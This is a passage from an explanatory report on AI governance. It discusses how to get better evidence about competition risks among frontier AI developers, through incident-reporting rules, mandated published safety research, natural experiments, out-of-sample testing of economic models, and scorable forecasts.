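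Agreement among experts shows what informed people believe after hearing each other's reasons. Discussing those reasons can reveal a misunderstanding or an argument that many had missed. But none of the experts has seen a race to superintelligence end, so even unanimous answers would rest on shared judgement rather than observed outcomes.

### Ways to get better evidence

Governments have begun to require some disclosure. The European Union already obliges developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, though Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that much depends on how regulators define a serious incident. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would give companies 72 hours to report critical safety incidents and require them to send the government confidential summaries of the risks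 from models they use internally. According to the Institute for Progress, the bill wouldn't require the figures on computing power, which the institute wants companies to publish voluntarily. AI Futures Project says many companies have begun to share information of this kind with METR.

AI Futures Project proposes a more demanding rule that avoids arguments about what counts as safety research. The government would make each company devote a minimum share of its computing power to work whose code and results it publishes, with limited exceptions. The share would start at about 5 per cent and might rise to 25 per cent. A company would have little reason to hide capability research in this work, because its rivals could use the results for free. But companies might keep their best methods out of the published work, which would make it less relevant to their newest models.

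New rules could also create natural experiments, in which researchers compare similar companies that happen to face different laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study covering the period to June 2026, describes American states as trying different approaches. Comparing states directly won't work well, because all the leading developers do business in the large ones. Researchers might learn more by comparing companies just above and just below the size at which a law applies, or the same company before and after the law takes effect.

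Anthropic's six-week delay could help test whether rivals slow down when one developer does. If the other companies published their research shares each month, we could see what they did. The result would still be hard to interpret because the news about cryptography came out less than a week after Anthropic announced the delay.

Researchers should also test models on data they didn't use to build them. For example, they could fit a model to half the players in an experiment and see how well it predicts the other half. The two predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han pre-registered were tested in a similar way, and both failed. No one has tested any of the economic models in the table this way with real developers.

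Forecasters can help by making predictions that others can score later. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can check the experts' estimates in 2030. But one outcome will be weak evidence about the risk from competition. If competition causes no catastrophe by then, that result will have been only about 1.14 times as likely under a forecast of 5 per cent as under one of 16.6 per cent. Scoring works better with many short-term questions. For example, forecasters could predict what share of its computing power each developer will use for safety work next year, but nobody can score those answers until the developers publish the figures.
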